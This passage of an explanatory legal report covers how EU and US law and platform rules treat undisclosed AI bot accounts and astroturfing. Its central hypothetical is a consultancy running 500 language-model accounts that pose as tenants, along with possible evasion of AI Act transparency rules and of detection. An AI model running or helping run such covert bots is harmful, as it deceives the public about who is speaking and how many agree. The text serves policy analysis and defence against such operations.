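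The DSA doesn't ban undisclosed bots, and a platform doesn't violate it just because some get through. Regulators judge whether the platform assessed the risk properly and responded adequately. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that Articles 34 and 35 never mention disinformation. Fake and bot accounts appear as examples in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. An industry code on disinformation, which became an official DSA code of conduct in February 2025, gives more detailed guidance.

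### Collecting Europeans' posts for training

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any post that can be linked to a person, even a public one. Developers therefore need a legal basis for training on such posts. Since they rarely have users' consent, they usually rely on "legitimate interests". To do so, a developer must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that users' rights don't outweigh it.

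The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that AI developers could use this basis. It said that users' reasonable expectations affect the balance, and that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because people may be able to extract some of the data from it.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions, prohibiting their use unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that a person has "manifestly made public". This may fit a public post about rent control, but it fits less well when software infers someone's politics from posts about other topics, as it might when summarising a user's history.

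In May 2025 a German court refused to stop Meta from training its models on adults' public posts. Meta had announced its plans and given users a way to object. Someone secretly building an astroturfing bot would do neither, and would struggle to show that deceiving the public is a legitimate interest under the GDPR. Researchers have a stronger case and some flexibility under the same law, but they still need safeguards such as removing identifying details.

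### California's bot law and its limits

California's SB 1001, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, is the best-known US law on bot disclosure. It defines a bot as an online account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". It prohibits using one to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the user of the bot also intends to

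- deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication, and
- do so to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote in an election.

Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot avoids liability. The law covers large websites and social networks, but lawmakers dropped an earlier proposal to make platforms investigate suspected bots.

These conditions exclude much of what people call astroturfing. A campaign for a bill in the state legislature isn't trying to influence a vote in an election. Even in a referendum campaign, the bots could make only honest arguments and deceive readers only about how many people agree. It's debatable whether that counts as deceiving them about "the content of the communication".

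Most later state laws cover other uses of AI. Utah and Maine have disclosure rules for businesses whose chatbots deal with consumers, and California has rules for companion chatbots. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text.

Federal law has no general counterpart to SB 1001. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and since October 2024 its rules have banned buying or selling fake followers and other fake signs of influence for commercial purposes. Other laws restrict foreign spending on elections and require some agents of foreign governments to register. None of these laws or rules requires a domestic political bot to disclose that it is a bot. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers unlawful, but the order can't repeal a state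 law.

#### Does a bot label violate free speech?

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. US courts often allow laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell, but they are much more sceptical when the speech is political. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down, on free speech grounds, a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material.

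Supporters of disclosure can reply that a label such as "automated account" leaves the message intact and doesn't name its author. But the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo have pointed out that if the authorities wrongly accuse an anonymous person of being a bot, that person may have to reveal who they are to prove otherwise. Detectors often mistake human posts for machine-written ones, so this is a serious objection to enforcing such a law with text detectors. The objection is weaker where investigators already have other evidence, such as records showing that one program controls hundreds of accounts.

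A law covering all political bots would therefore be harder to defend in court than SB 1001, which was worded narrowly partly because of such objections.

### The rules of X, Meta and Reddit

Platforms can ban accounts that the law allows. They revise their rules often. The table shows the main rules as of late 2025.

| | X | Meta | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | Allowed within limits, but not fake or coordinated inauthentic ones | Personal Facebook profiles must belong to real people, and networks of fake accounts are banned | Allowed within limits, though communities can ban them |
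| Labels | Developers' bots must state what they are and who is responsible | Labels for realistic AI images, video and audio, but not for ordinary text posts | No site-wide label for AI-written posts |
| Proof of being human | Checks on suspicious activity, with optional identity checks for some paying users | Can ask suspicious accounts for identification or a video selfie | Plan announced in May 2025 to have outside services check some users without telling Reddit their names |
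| Training on posts | X trains its own models on them, but bars developers from using them to train foundation models | Meta trains on adults' public posts, but bars others from collecting data automatically without permission | Licensed to companies including Google and OpenAI, with no training allowed without permission |

X and Meta reserve the right to train models on users' posts but deny it to others, while Reddit sells it. The platforms' restrictions protect a commercial asset at least as much as they protect users. They also make bot detectors harder to build, because defenders need realistic machine-written posts to train them and may need the platform's permission to make those posts.

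Platforms' restrictions are mostly contract terms, and courts don't always enforce them as platforms would like. In January 2024 a US judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit a company from collecting public data while logged out. In Europe, that company would still have to comply with the GDPR.

### Five hundred accounts for rent control

Suppose a consultancy in an EU country retrains an open-weight model on local users' posts. It then runs 500 accounts on X, Facebook and Reddit that pose as ordinary tenants and argue for rent control, often in replies to other people. The accounts don't disclose that they are bots, and nobody reviews what they post.

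| Rule | Does it apply? | To whom? | How would a breach come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1): tell people | Yes, at least when the bots reply to people | The consultancy, as provider | A platform's investigation, a complaint or a leak |
| AI Act, Article 50(2): mark the text | Yes | The consultancy, as provider | An inspection of its software |
| AI Act, Article 50(4): label the text | Yes, for posts that make a real point | The consultancy, as deployer | Evidence linking unlabelled posts to its system |
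| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Yes, on platforms above the size threshold | The platform | Audits, Commission investigations or outside research |
| GDPR | Yes, if the training posts can be linked to people | The consultancy | A leak, an inspection or a complaint by someone whose words reappear |
| SB 1001 | No, unless it tries to influence how Californians vote and meets the law's other conditions | The person using the bots | An investigation by the state |
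| Platform rules | Yes | The account holder | Account behaviour, shared equipment or links between accounts |

The EU's political advertising law, which has applied since October 2025, may also require the posts to name their sponsor if a client is paying for them. The law covers messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections.

The consultancy has one possible defence under Articles 50(1) and 50(2), which is that it isn't a provider. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who puts a system on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, and a covert operator avoids using any name. The guidelines don't discuss this case. A court would probably be reluctant to let an operator avoid a transparency rule by hiding its identity, but a regulator would have a stronger case under Article 50(4) because the definition of a deployer doesn't mention a name.

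A missing label won't expose the bots, because human posts have no label either. A regulator would first need to learn that the accounts were automated, then who ran them. The platform is best placed to detect the automation, and may also have payment or connection records that help identify the operator. Anyone can complain to a national authority under the AI Act, but a reader who suspects an account can rarely supply evidence that it is automated or of who runs it.

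### What happens once someone is caught?

A national authority would normally enforce the AI Act against the consultancy. The EU's AI Office supervises systems when the same company or group makes both the system and its model, which isn't the case here.

Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If the consultancy's turnover is €2 million, it would face a fine of at most €60,000, which a large contract could cover. For its most serious breaches, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, with no such reduction for small companies. The consultancy could therefore be fined more for how it obtained its training data than for the bots.

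The AI Act also applies to operators outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see the output, but fines against them can be hard to collect. France's data protection authority fined the US facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, then another €5.2 million in 2023 because it hadn't complied with the first decision. A foreign intelligence service would be even harder to punish. But commercial firms run some influence operations, and European regulators can act directly against those based in the EU, such as the French agency that Anthropic linked to more than 250 X accounts.

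Platforms are easier to find than bot operators and have more to lose. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, partly because X sold its blue "verified" tick without meaningfully checking who was behind an account. The Commission treated this as misleading design, and the fine didn't depend on identifying any bot. A year earlier, the Commission had opened an investigation of TikTok, partly over automated manipulation around Romania's presidential election.

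For now, the most realistic sanction against the 500 accounts is for the platforms to remove them. This works whether the operator is at home or abroad, and nobody has to identify the operator first. But the operator keeps the model and can try again.

### Proving that a user is human

A platform could make that harder by asking users to prove they are people. Proof of personhood aims to show that an account belongs to a real person, and ideally that this person doesn't have another, without showing who they are as an ordinary identity check does. If the platform could reliably limit each person to one account, the consultancy would need 500 people to take part.

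However, the check can't show who writes the posts. A real person could pass it and then let a language model run the account. The check limits the number of accounts better than it limits automation. That could still help against astroturfing, which misleads people through the number of accounts involved.

Verification mainly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Even if a platform checked only suspicious accounts, false alarms would force many real users to verify themselves. Some have no suitable document or device. Others, such as dissidents and abuse victims, may be in danger if their identities leak. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging platform, said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users.

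Technical designs can reduce this risk. An independent service can check a user's identity document and confirm to the platform only that the user is a person. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises so that they can later prove they are unique without giving a name. But iris scans are sensitive data, and Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting them in the country in March 2024.

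The Commission's guidelines suggest using digital credentials to identify AI agents and the people they act for, rather than to check that users are human. The EU's planned digital identity wallets could hold these credentials. This would spare human users the check and help honest operators comply with the law, but covert operators would not present a credential. Requiring proof from everyone would close that gap, but it would make anonymous speech depend on whoever issues the proof. A more proportionate approach is to ask for proof only when an account's behaviour gives good reason for suspicion, accept several kinds of evidence, and let people appeal.
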